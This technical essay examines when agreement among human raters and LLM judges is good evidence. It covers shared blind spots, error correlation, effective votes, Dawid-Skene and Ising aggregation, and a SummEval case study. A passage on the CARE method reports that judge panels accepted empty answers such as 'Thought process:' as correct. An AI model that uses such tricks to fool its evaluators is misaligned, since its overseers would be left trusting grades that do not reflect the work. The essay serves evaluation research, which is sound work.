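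A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the line-up argument relies heavily on an assumption of independence and includes no data from real line-ups. Readers commenting on the post point out that if one suspect is blond and the other has black hair, 100 witnesses may agree simply because they all saw blond hair. We should expect honest witnesses to be unanimous in that case, so their agreement is no sign that anything has gone wrong.

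The same is often true of AI outputs, many of which are obviously fine. Suppose every rater always passes the same 80% of good outputs and passes each of the others half the time. Each rater still passes 90% of good outputs, but now at least 80% get a unanimous pass, however large the panel. The likelihood ratio approaches 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 as the panel grows and never falls below 1. The table gives the share of bad outputs among those that every rater passes.

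| Raters | All errors independent | Shared blind spot, good outputs passed independently | Shared blind spot, most good outputs obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 16 | Almost 0% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| 30 | Almost 0% | 34% | 2.7% |

The effect also disappears if the raters have no blind spot, or if they sometimes catch the bad outputs that fall in it. Suppose each rater passes deceptive outputs 80% of the time instead of always, but still passes 30% of bad outputs overall. Good outputs would then be more likely than deceptive ones to pass unanimously, and each extra rater would make a unanimous pass more reliable. About 0.7% of the outputs passed by all ten of ten raters would be bad.

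The medicines team's five raters unanimously passed 188 of 200 answers. If each rater independently passed 90% of good answers, all five would pass only 59% of them, or about 118 of 200 even if every answer were good. So this panel doesn't fit that model. Each rater may pass about 99% of good answers, or most of the answers may have been easy to grade. With a 99% pass rate and the same blind spot, a unanimous pass would count against an answer only in a panel of 161 or more. Panels of three to ten raters therefore rarely need to treat unanimity as suspicious. A more common problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that extra raters add almost nothing.

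### Evidence from four different models

Real panels can do much better than the blind-spot example. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the same problems once, without seeing one another's work. Liu reports that they were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

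On inspection, two of the six were grading errors. In one, the models gave the right pH values in a slightly different format from the answer key. Liu counts the other four, or 2% of the questions, as real shared errors. For instance, all four models set up a particle accelerator problem in the same mistaken way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Another case is more doubtful, because the models gave an enthalpy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram.

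These rates are shares of all the questions, but someone holding a unanimous answer needs to know how often *unanimous* answers are wrong. The four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, so six errors amount to 23% of their unanimous answers, or 15% without the two grading errors. Liu's results for the other benchmarks also vary widely:

| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimously wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of unanimous answers |
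|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 85% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 53% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 13% | 3.0% | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48% | 14.3% | 30% |

The 0.4% for MATH-500 is about two problems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of none in 530. The rate on olympiad problems is ten times higher. Agreement was still informative on every benchmark. On GPQA, the panel's most common answer was right 37% of the time, while its unanimous answers were right 77% of the time. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 73% and 93%.

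Liu calls the rate at which the whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. For a panel of M models, the formula is

Floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

Here p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, which varies with the question's difficulty. E[(1 − p)ᴹ] is the average chance that all M models are wrong, and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. If a is the models' average accuracy and ρ the correlation between their errors, and the difficulties follow a beta distribution, then

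E[(1 − p)ᴹ] = Π [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

and the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1.

If four models have an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured for models from different families, then k is 1 and the chance that all four are wrong is 0.3 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × 3.3/4, or about 12.3%. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. But the four wrong models may not all give the same wrong answer. If s is one half, they agree only one time in 16, which lowers the floor to about 0.8%.

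This version of the formula assumes a single popular wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, it predicted a floor of 41% when the actual floor was 14%. Liu therefore adds up the contributions of several popular wrong answers, and the predictions for the seven benchmarks are then off by 0.9 percentage points on average. Either way, a team has to get a, ρ and s from questions with known answers, so it can't work out its floor from agreement alone.

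The models in this study produced answers rather than grading someone else's. Wrong answers to an open maths problem can differ widely, but pass-or-fail raters who are wrong about the same output must give it the same grade. For pass-or-fail grades, s is therefore 1, and the floor in the worked example is the full 12.3%. Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to a milder form of the same problem, since a fixed list of options makes wrong models more likely to choose the same answer. The near-zero rates on competition maths are good evidence about independently produced answers, but they don't carry over to a panel that marks outputs acceptable or unacceptable.

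Agreement among votes from a single model is weaker evidence still. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled Qwen3-8B, a small model, eight times on each of a set of medical exam questions. All eight answers agreed immediately on 59% of the MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong (100 of 746). On MedXpertQA, which is written for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The questions differ from Liu's and the model is much weaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using different models. But the results show that unanimity can be very weak evidence when all the votes come from one model and the questions are too hard for it.

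LLM judges face the same risk. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. They give an example in which all 17 judges preferred one chatbot's answer but the human label favored the other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine LLM judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

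### When agreement is strong evidence

A unanimous pass is strong evidence that an output is good only if the whole panel would pass very few bad outputs. If b is the share of bad outputs that every rater would pass, a unanimous pass can't multiply the odds that an output is good by more than 1/b, however many raters there are. Suppose a team starts with 10% bad outputs and wants no more than 1% among those it accepts. The odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of 11, so b has to be below about 9%. To get down to 0.1% bad, b would have to be below 0.9%. The team can estimate b only by testing the panel on outputs already known to be bad.

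The raters must also be able to tell good outputs from bad. If each rater passes 99% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones, a good output is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a bad one. Five passes from such raters would multiply the odds that an output is good by only about 1.6, even if the raters were fully independent and however high their raw agreement was.

Raters should vote before they see one another's grades. Wang and colleagues studied a system that responded to disagreement among its eight samples by running further rounds, which supplied the earlier answers, new evidence and an instruction to converge. The error rate was 13.4% when all eight agreed in the first round, but 58.2% when agreement took four rounds. Harder questions take longer to settle, which probably explains much of the difference. Discussion can also make raters more competent by giving them facts they lacked.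 But agreement after discussion isn't the same evidence as several separate judgments, and a panel that wants both can record its votes before the discussion starts.

Agreement is stronger evidence that a verdict is right when each rater draws on different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on a patient, so each doctor adds new information. Even then, something about the patient might make all the tests unreliable. For the medicines assistant, one pharmacist could check doses against the national formulary while another used the manufacturers' leaflets.

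Agreement is stronger evidence when the raters could easily have disagreed. If five raters each write down the maximum safe dose before reading the assistant's answer, and all five figures match the assistant's, that is better evidence than if all five tick a box marked "acceptable". Raters who don't know the dose will usually write different figures, but they could all tick the box. However, all five could still write the same wrong figure if they learned it from the same source.

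## Testing whether raters make the same mistakes

A team can test for shared mistakes if it already knows the correct grades for some of its items. It finds each rater's errors and measures how often they fall on the same items. It then converts the result into an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. For panels of LLM judges, this number has repeatedly been about two, whether the panel had nine judges or 32.

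### From errors to effective votes

For each rater, write a 1 next to every item the rater graded wrongly and a 0 next to the rest. For any two raters, let a be the number of items both got wrong, b and c the numbers that only the first and only the second got wrong, and d the number both got right. The correlation between their errors, called the phi coefficient, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

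The phi coefficient (φ) is 1 when two raters always err on the same items and 0 when their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts. Suppose each rater is wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 9 items. If both are wrong on 17, then φ = (17 × 57 − 13 × 13) / (30 × 70), or 0.38.

The calculation has to use errors, not grades. Two perfect raters always give the same grades, so their grades have a correlation of 1, but they share no mistakes.

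Averaging φ over every pair of raters gives the mean error correlation. For k raters,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation]

The formula comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for interviews with clusters of people, such as neighbors, whose answers tend to be alike. Correlation among k votes multiplies the variance of their average by the factor in the denominator. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

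For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same mean correlation hardly helps:

| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches a limit of 1 / 0.391 = 2.56. Lowering the correlation raises the effective number far more than adding judges does. At a correlation of 0.2, nine judges would count as 3.5 votes, and the limit would be 5.

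The same calculation works for a panel that mixes people and models. Suppose the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2 for any two of the medicines team's three pharmacists, 0.6 for its two LLM judges, and 0.1 for any pharmacist and LLM judge. The mean over the ten pairs is 0.18, so the five raters count as 2.9 independent votes. With the same correlations, a panel of one pharmacist and four LLM judges would have a mean of 0.4 and count as 1.9.

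Panels with the same effective number of votes can be wrong at different rates. Imagine two panels of nine, in which every rater passes 30% of bad outputs and the errors on bad outputs have a correlation of 0.58, so each panel is equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. The first has the shared blind spot described earlier, so 20% of bad outputs fool everybody. In the second, 42% of bad outputs are tricky and fool each rater 71% of the time, while the rest fool nobody. The first panel unanimously passes 20% of bad outputs, and the second only 2%. Under majority voting, however, the first passes 20% and the second 39%. A team that relies on unanimous passes should therefore also count how often every rater passes a bad output.

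### Nine judges on items with 100 human labels

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026 by Guneet Kohli of Apple. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

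Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three data sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct. MNLI and SNLI use the three-way task. In AlphaNLI, raters choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is set in advance.

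To measure how much the correlation hurt the panel's performance, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges voted independently. For each judge, Kohli estimated how often it confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation drew each judge's vote at random from those rates and took the majority.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
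|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 points short of the prediction. It barely beat its best member there and did worse than its best member on the other three. Voting still had some value for a team without labels, which can't know which judge is best. On MNLI, the vote scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%.

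All nine judges chose the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). If judges with the same error rates had made their mistakes independently, their unanimous labels would have been correct about 99.98% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same label, while the expected number with independent errors is less than one.

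Kohli tested whether the judges fail together because some items are hard. He shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The mean correlation fell to 0.06. Items can still be hard for language models in ways that they aren't for people, and human disagreement wouldn't reveal that. Whether this explains the shared errors makes little difference to someone relying on the panel, since the judges get those items wrong together either way.

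Choosing models from different companies did little to prevent shared mistakes. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel, because the better judges tended to fail on the same items.

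Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456, lowered the effective number to 1.94, and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18.

Kohli also estimated, much more roughly, that ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli drew the ten labels from the pool of 100 instead of following individual people, which hides any habits that particular people share. The human majority also defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. Both choices can make people look more independent than they are, and the figures are weak evidence about three pharmacists who trained on the same handbook.

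### Weak points in the measurement

Wrong labels are the greatest danger in any such test because they can make independent raters appear to share mistakes. Suppose nine pass-or-fail raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, but 5% of the labels are wrong. On the mislabeled items, most raters give the right grade, and the team counts those grades as shared mistakes. The raters' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.25, and the panel would seem to be worth 3 independent votes instead of 9. The labels therefore have to be much more accurate than the raters.

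The human majority is sometimes a poor standard in Kohli's study. A third of the items came from the most contested part of each data set, and the top two labels tied on 28 of the 3,000 items. All nine judges got 51 MNLI items wrong. On 22 of those, the most common human label had less than half of the votes, and only 5 of the 51 came from the least contested third.

Bad labels don't seem to explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges' effective number of votes was 2.67, only slightly higher than on the full set. Changing the correct answer on every tied item moved the effective number by at most 1.3%. RewardBench doesn't rely on these human majorities, and the effective number was even lower there. The figure of 90.9% on unanimous items is less certain, since some of those "errors" are probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous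 sentence.

The judges also gave only short categorical answers. Raters can make more kinds of mistakes when grading a long report or a piece of code, so their errors might coincide less often. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result needed repeating on newer ones.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

The broadest evidence that models share errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

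This measure differs from phi, which measures whether two raters are wrong on the same items, even if they give different wrong grades. Phi is the right measure for pass-or-fail grading, where each item has only one possible wrong grade.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after adjusting for company and architecture. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy, idiosyncratic mistakes. Whatever the cause, upgrading every judge on a panel may make their errors less independent even as each judge becomes more accurate.

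They also showed that a judge can share errors with the model it is grading. When they used a judge model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement on the same three data sets with 32 mostly newer judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. By the formula, these figures imply mean correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than for Kohli's nine judges. Part of the rise may come from the panel's make-up, which had five models from OpenAI and four each from several other companies. On 1,000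 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was worth 1.68 votes.

Li and colleagues also show that the effective panel size depends on what the votes are for. At estimating how people's opinions divide on each item, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people across the three data sets. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' deviations from human opinion were, gave effective sizes of 4.2 to 6.5. A panel can score well on variety and still miss human opinion badly, so a report that gives an effective panel size should also explain how it is defined.

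Li and colleagues found that the most accurate individual judges did not make the best panel. They started with the top five or seven and replaced one or two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. In every case, some swap raised both the panel's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety measure, by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

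Shared errors also appear when judges grade against detailed criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. In the cases where Jev was most confident but contradicted the human label, the LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% that independent errors would have produced.

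That figure is striking for models that work so differently, but it probably overstates the shared error. Labels are most likely to be wrong where a good classifier confidently contradicts them. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that people may have followed unstated conventions. On six of the seven sets of graded criteria, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower grades on average than the human raters. The judges could be applying the written criteria more strictly than people do, in which case their lower grades would reflect a shared standard more than a shared mistake.

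*RoPoLL* (2026) reports even lower ceilings for another panel. The mean correlations among its 13 judges range from 0.49 to 0.71, which give ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4 votes. These may be correlations between scores rather than errors, since the paper describes them as correlations between judges and attributes the highest to judges converging on similar scores. If so, the ceilings are too low, because good judges' scores rise and fall together with the quality of the outputs.

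Two further studies compare a vote with the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim tested many combinations of three models on three benchmarks. The vote beat the strongest member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations, respectively. One of the diversity measures Kim tested was almost perfectly correlated with the models' average inaccuracy, so a team that picks judges by such a measure may just be picking inaccurate ones.

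### Dawid-Skene estimation

All these panels counted every vote equally. A better way of counting might recover some of the lost accuracy, and the classic candidate dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater passes the provisionally good items and the provisionally bad ones.
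3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is good, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement works well when they err independently, because accurate raters then agree with the consensus more often than careless ones do. But when some raters share errors, they also agree with one another more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

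Suppose five raters grade a set of answers, half of which are good. A, B and C rely on the same handbook and always give the same grade, which is right 80% of the time. D and E grade independently of the handbook and each other, and each is also right 80% of the time. A, B and C always form the majority, so the method starts by treating their grade as the truth. It then estimates that A, B and C are 100% accurate and that D and E are each 68% accurate, since each matches the handbook grade on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers. D and E can't outweigh three raters with an estimated accuracy of 100%, so later rounds don't change the estimates. The method therefore estimates that its final grades are 100% accurate, although they are right only 80% of the time.

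Counting the handbook readers as a single vote would leave three independent votes, and the majority would be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

On Kohli's data, Dawid-Skene estimation scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the 72.0% from majority vote. It matched or nearly matched majority vote on SNLI and RewardBench, and it gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, about 11% of the 7.6-point gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if its judges erred independently. No other stable method that Kohli tried closed more of the gap on any data set. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires labels, gained at most 0.2 points. Setting the weights from the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli regarded that method as unstable.

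### Methods that model the shared errors

The votes in the handbook example contain a clue that Dawid-Skene estimation misses. D and E agree with each other on 68% of answers. If the handbook were always right, and D and E made independent mistakes on 32% of answers, they would agree on only 56% (0.68² + 0.32²). The extra agreement suggests that D and E both know something the handbook gets wrong.

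Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use patterns like this one. An Ising model is a tool from physics that describes how neighboring magnets pull one another into line. The researchers, from Amazon Web Services, apply it to judges who vote 0 or 1:

P(votes | true label y) ∝ exp[ Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ ]

Here Jⱼ is judge j's vote, hⱼ is that judge's own leaning when the true label is y, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between judges j and k. The second sum runs over every pair of judges. A positive coupling means the two judges vote 1 together more often than their separate leanings would produce. As in Dawid-Skene estimation, the method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the judges' parameters, without an answer key.

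In the simpler version, the couplings are the same for both true labels, and the verdict is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundant judges. In the fuller version, the couplings can differ between labels, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the true label, so one judge's vote alone doesn't help identify the label. If the judges vote together on items with one label and split on items with the other, the amount of agreement reveals the label, and a large panel can reach almost perfect accuracy.

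Researchers tested ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Summarization | 0.561 | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

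The weighted vote assumes independence and learns its weights from the votes, much as Dawid-Skene estimation does. The better Ising model beat it by 9.2 percentage points on relevance, 9.8 on toxicity and 6.9 on summarization. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, a summary for general readers, gives these gains as relative increases of 9% to 14%.

The method needs many votes. With ten judges there are 45 couplings to estimate, or 90 if they differ between labels, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. Four of the ten judges added almost nothing on relevance and toxicity, where Balasubramanian and colleagues had already reached 0.90 and 0.79 with the other six in an earlier version of the paper. On summarization, the extra judges raised the best Ising result from 0.68 to 0.81, while the result for a plain majority vote fell from 0.60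 to 0.56.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared error more directly. It assumes that each judge's score reflects the true quality of an answer plus a few hidden influences, such as the answer's length or style, that sway several judges at once. CARE uses the correlations among the scores to separate links between particular pairs of judges from influences that affect the whole panel. It then treats the strongest panel-wide influence as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that influence. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no grades and preferences by sorting the judges into three roughly independent groups and comparing them.

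CARE-Tensor beat majority voting on all six classification and preference data sets, by margins ranging from 3 points (choosing the safer of two answers) to 21 points (choosing the better summary). Dawid-Skene estimation did worse than majority voting on three of them. CARE also helped against some crude tricks. When an answer was just an empty phrase such as "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. For the phrase "Solution", however, CARE-Tensor only lowered the rate from 56% to 37%.

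The judges in these tests were small models with at most 14 billion parameters, so frontier judges may leave less room for improvement. CARE reduced scoring error the most on UltraFeedback, by 26.8% compared with majority voting and 9% compared with a simple average of the scores. *RoPoLL* points out that UltraFeedback's reference labels come from GPT-4, so the reduction shows that the combined score is closer to another model's opinion.

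### Reconciling the gains with Kohli's result

Kohli found that better vote counting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, while the Ising models and CARE made large gains. The different measures of improvement don't explain this disparity. Even assuming independent votes would always be right, the better Ising model closed at least 55% of the gap between the plain majority and perfect accuracy on relevance, 32% on toxicity and 56% on summarization.

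One likely reason is that the methods used, Dawid-Skene estimation and accuracy weighting, both ignore the dependence between judges. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, but did not test CARE or an Ising model.

The tasks differ too. The plain majority vote scored 0.561 on a set of summaries split about evenly between correct and incorrect, barely better than guessing. Most of the judges probably favored one answer heavily, and a method that estimates this bias can correct for it without finding new information in the votes. Kohli's judges chose among three labels and made more varied errors, many on contested items, where even a perfect method might not reproduce the human majority.

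The panels' make-up may also matter. The Amazon panel had three Claude models, three Llama models, two from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek, so it probably contained clusters of near-duplicates that a statistical model of pairwise links can discount. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was spread across companies, which leaves fewer raters outside the correlated group whose ratings could reveal the shared mistakes.

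A team needs to know whether the repaired panel beats its best single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge outperformed every stable counting method on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main results compare only ways of combining votes, so they don't show whether the Ising models beat the best single judge. A team with a few hundred labelled items can run the comparison itself.

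### What nobody can learn from votes alone

The clue in the handbook example has two possible explanations. In the first, the handbook is right 80% of the time, and D and E are independent and also right 80% of the time. In the second, the handbook is always right, and D and E are each right 68% of the time but share a misconception, so they are both wrong on 16% of answers instead of the 10% expected if they were independent.

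Both readings predict exactly the same votes, so no number of votes can favor one over the other. In each, D and E both match the handbook on 52% of answers, only one does on 32%, and neither does on 16%. But the readings lead to opposite verdicts on that last 16%, where D and E are right about 80% of the answers in the first reading and none in the second.

An error that every rater shares is even harder to detect, because it leaves no pattern in the votes. If the medicines team's five raters all pass 20 answers that repeat the outdated dose limit, the table of votes is the same as if those answers had been correct. Any method that uses only that table must give the same verdicts in both cases, so if it would pass the correct answers, it also passes the dangerous ones.

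Each method gets around this by making an assumption that can't be checked from the votes. Dawid-Skene estimation assumes that raters' errors are independent and that most raters are right more often than wrong. Without the second assumption, the same votes would also fit the reverse of every label. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length affected all their scores more than accuracy did, CARE would treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges whose scores most favored long answers. Zhao, Shin and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which influence is quality when the assumption is in doubt.

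Checking a few answers against an outside source can be enough to tell the two readings apart. In the handbook example, the team could look up the correct doses for five of the answers on which D and E both reject the handbook's grade. If the first reading were true, the handbook would be right on all five only about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵). A single error by the handbook on these answers would rule out the second reading.

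## Checking that raters judge the property being claimed

Raters can agree far beyond chance and make independent mistakes, yet still grade something other than the claimed property, such as politeness instead of safety. In the best-documented example, two panels graded the same summaries of news articles.

### Two consistent panels that disagree

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reports grades for 1,600 machine-written summaries, made by running 16 systems on the same 100 articles. Three experts who had written about summarization and five crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk graded each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the article supports the summary's facts), fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions, but the correlation between the experts' average grades and the crowdworkers' was close to zero.

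Narayanan used these grades to test an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B. Across the four qualities, its average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The judge's grades were the same in both comparisons, so whether a team adopted the judge could well depend on which group of raters the team used to validate it.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
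|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| LLM judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A weak judge can't explain the gap, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' grades no better than the judge did. Increasing model size 64-fold from the smallest model in the same family raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed below 0.06 throughout.

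Random noise can't explain it either. The reliability of a panel's average grade depends on the reliability of a single rater, R₁, and the number of raters, k:

Rₖ = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

For coherence, the reliability of a single rater (R₁) was 0.56 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. The panel of three experts therefore has a reliability of 0.79, and the panel of five crowdworkers has 0.83. Three crowdworkers would have 0.74. A panel's reliability (Rₖ) also limits how well any other measure can correlate with its ratings. The limit is √Rₖ, or about 0.9 for both panels. Researchers often divide a correlation by this limit to correct for noisy grades. Doing so here would raise the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence from 0.030 to 0.033.

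### Whether the grades distinguish the systems

The purpose of SummEval is to compare summarization systems, so Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's grades was tied to the system that wrote the summary. This share is called eta squared:

η² = Σ nₛ(average for system s − overall average)² / Σ (grade − overall average)²

The top sum runs over the systems, each with nₛ items, and the bottom sum runs over all the items. Suppose the medicines company grades 100 answers from each of two assistants. The averages are 4.2 and 3.8, and the variance of all 200 grades is 0.4. Each assistant's average is 0.2 away from the overall average of 4.0, so η² is 0.2² / 0.4, or 10%.

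Even if the systems made no difference, their averages would vary a little by chance. The expected η² would then be (number of systems − 1) / (number of items − 1), which is 0.5% for the two assistants and 0.9% for SummEval.

The experts' η² ranged from 18% for relevance to 34% for consistency. The crowdworkers' ranged from 0.6% to 1.2%, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' grades therefore can't support a claim that one system writes better summaries than another, however closely they agree with each other.

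Narayanan stresses that none of this shows which panel is right, or that crowdworkers are poor raters. For factual consistency, though, there are good reasons to side with the experts. Several systems copy whole sentences from the article, which rarely introduces a false statement, and the experts gave them averages of at least 4.97 out of 5. They gave an average of 3.27 to one system that composes its own sentences. The crowdworkers' consistency grades did not differ detectably between systems. Fabbri and colleagues also describe an accurate summary that contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8.

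It is still unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. A reliability of 0.83 implies that about 83% of the variation in their average grades is consistent between workers. Which article was summarized accounts for only 11% to 16% of the variation (chance alone would give 6%), and which system wrote the summary accounts for about 1%. Summary length had almost no correlation with their grades. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that an overall impression of each summary had influenced all four grades, but the crowdworkers' averages across the four grades didn't match the experts' either.

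A bookkeeping error would produce the same pattern. The grading interface shuffled the summaries of each article. If all five grades for one summary were recorded under another summary of the same article, the crowdworkers would still appear to agree with one another, but their grades would be unrelated to the systems or the experts' opinions. This is speculation, but somebody could test it by reading a few dozen summaries to which all five crowdworkers gave low grades.

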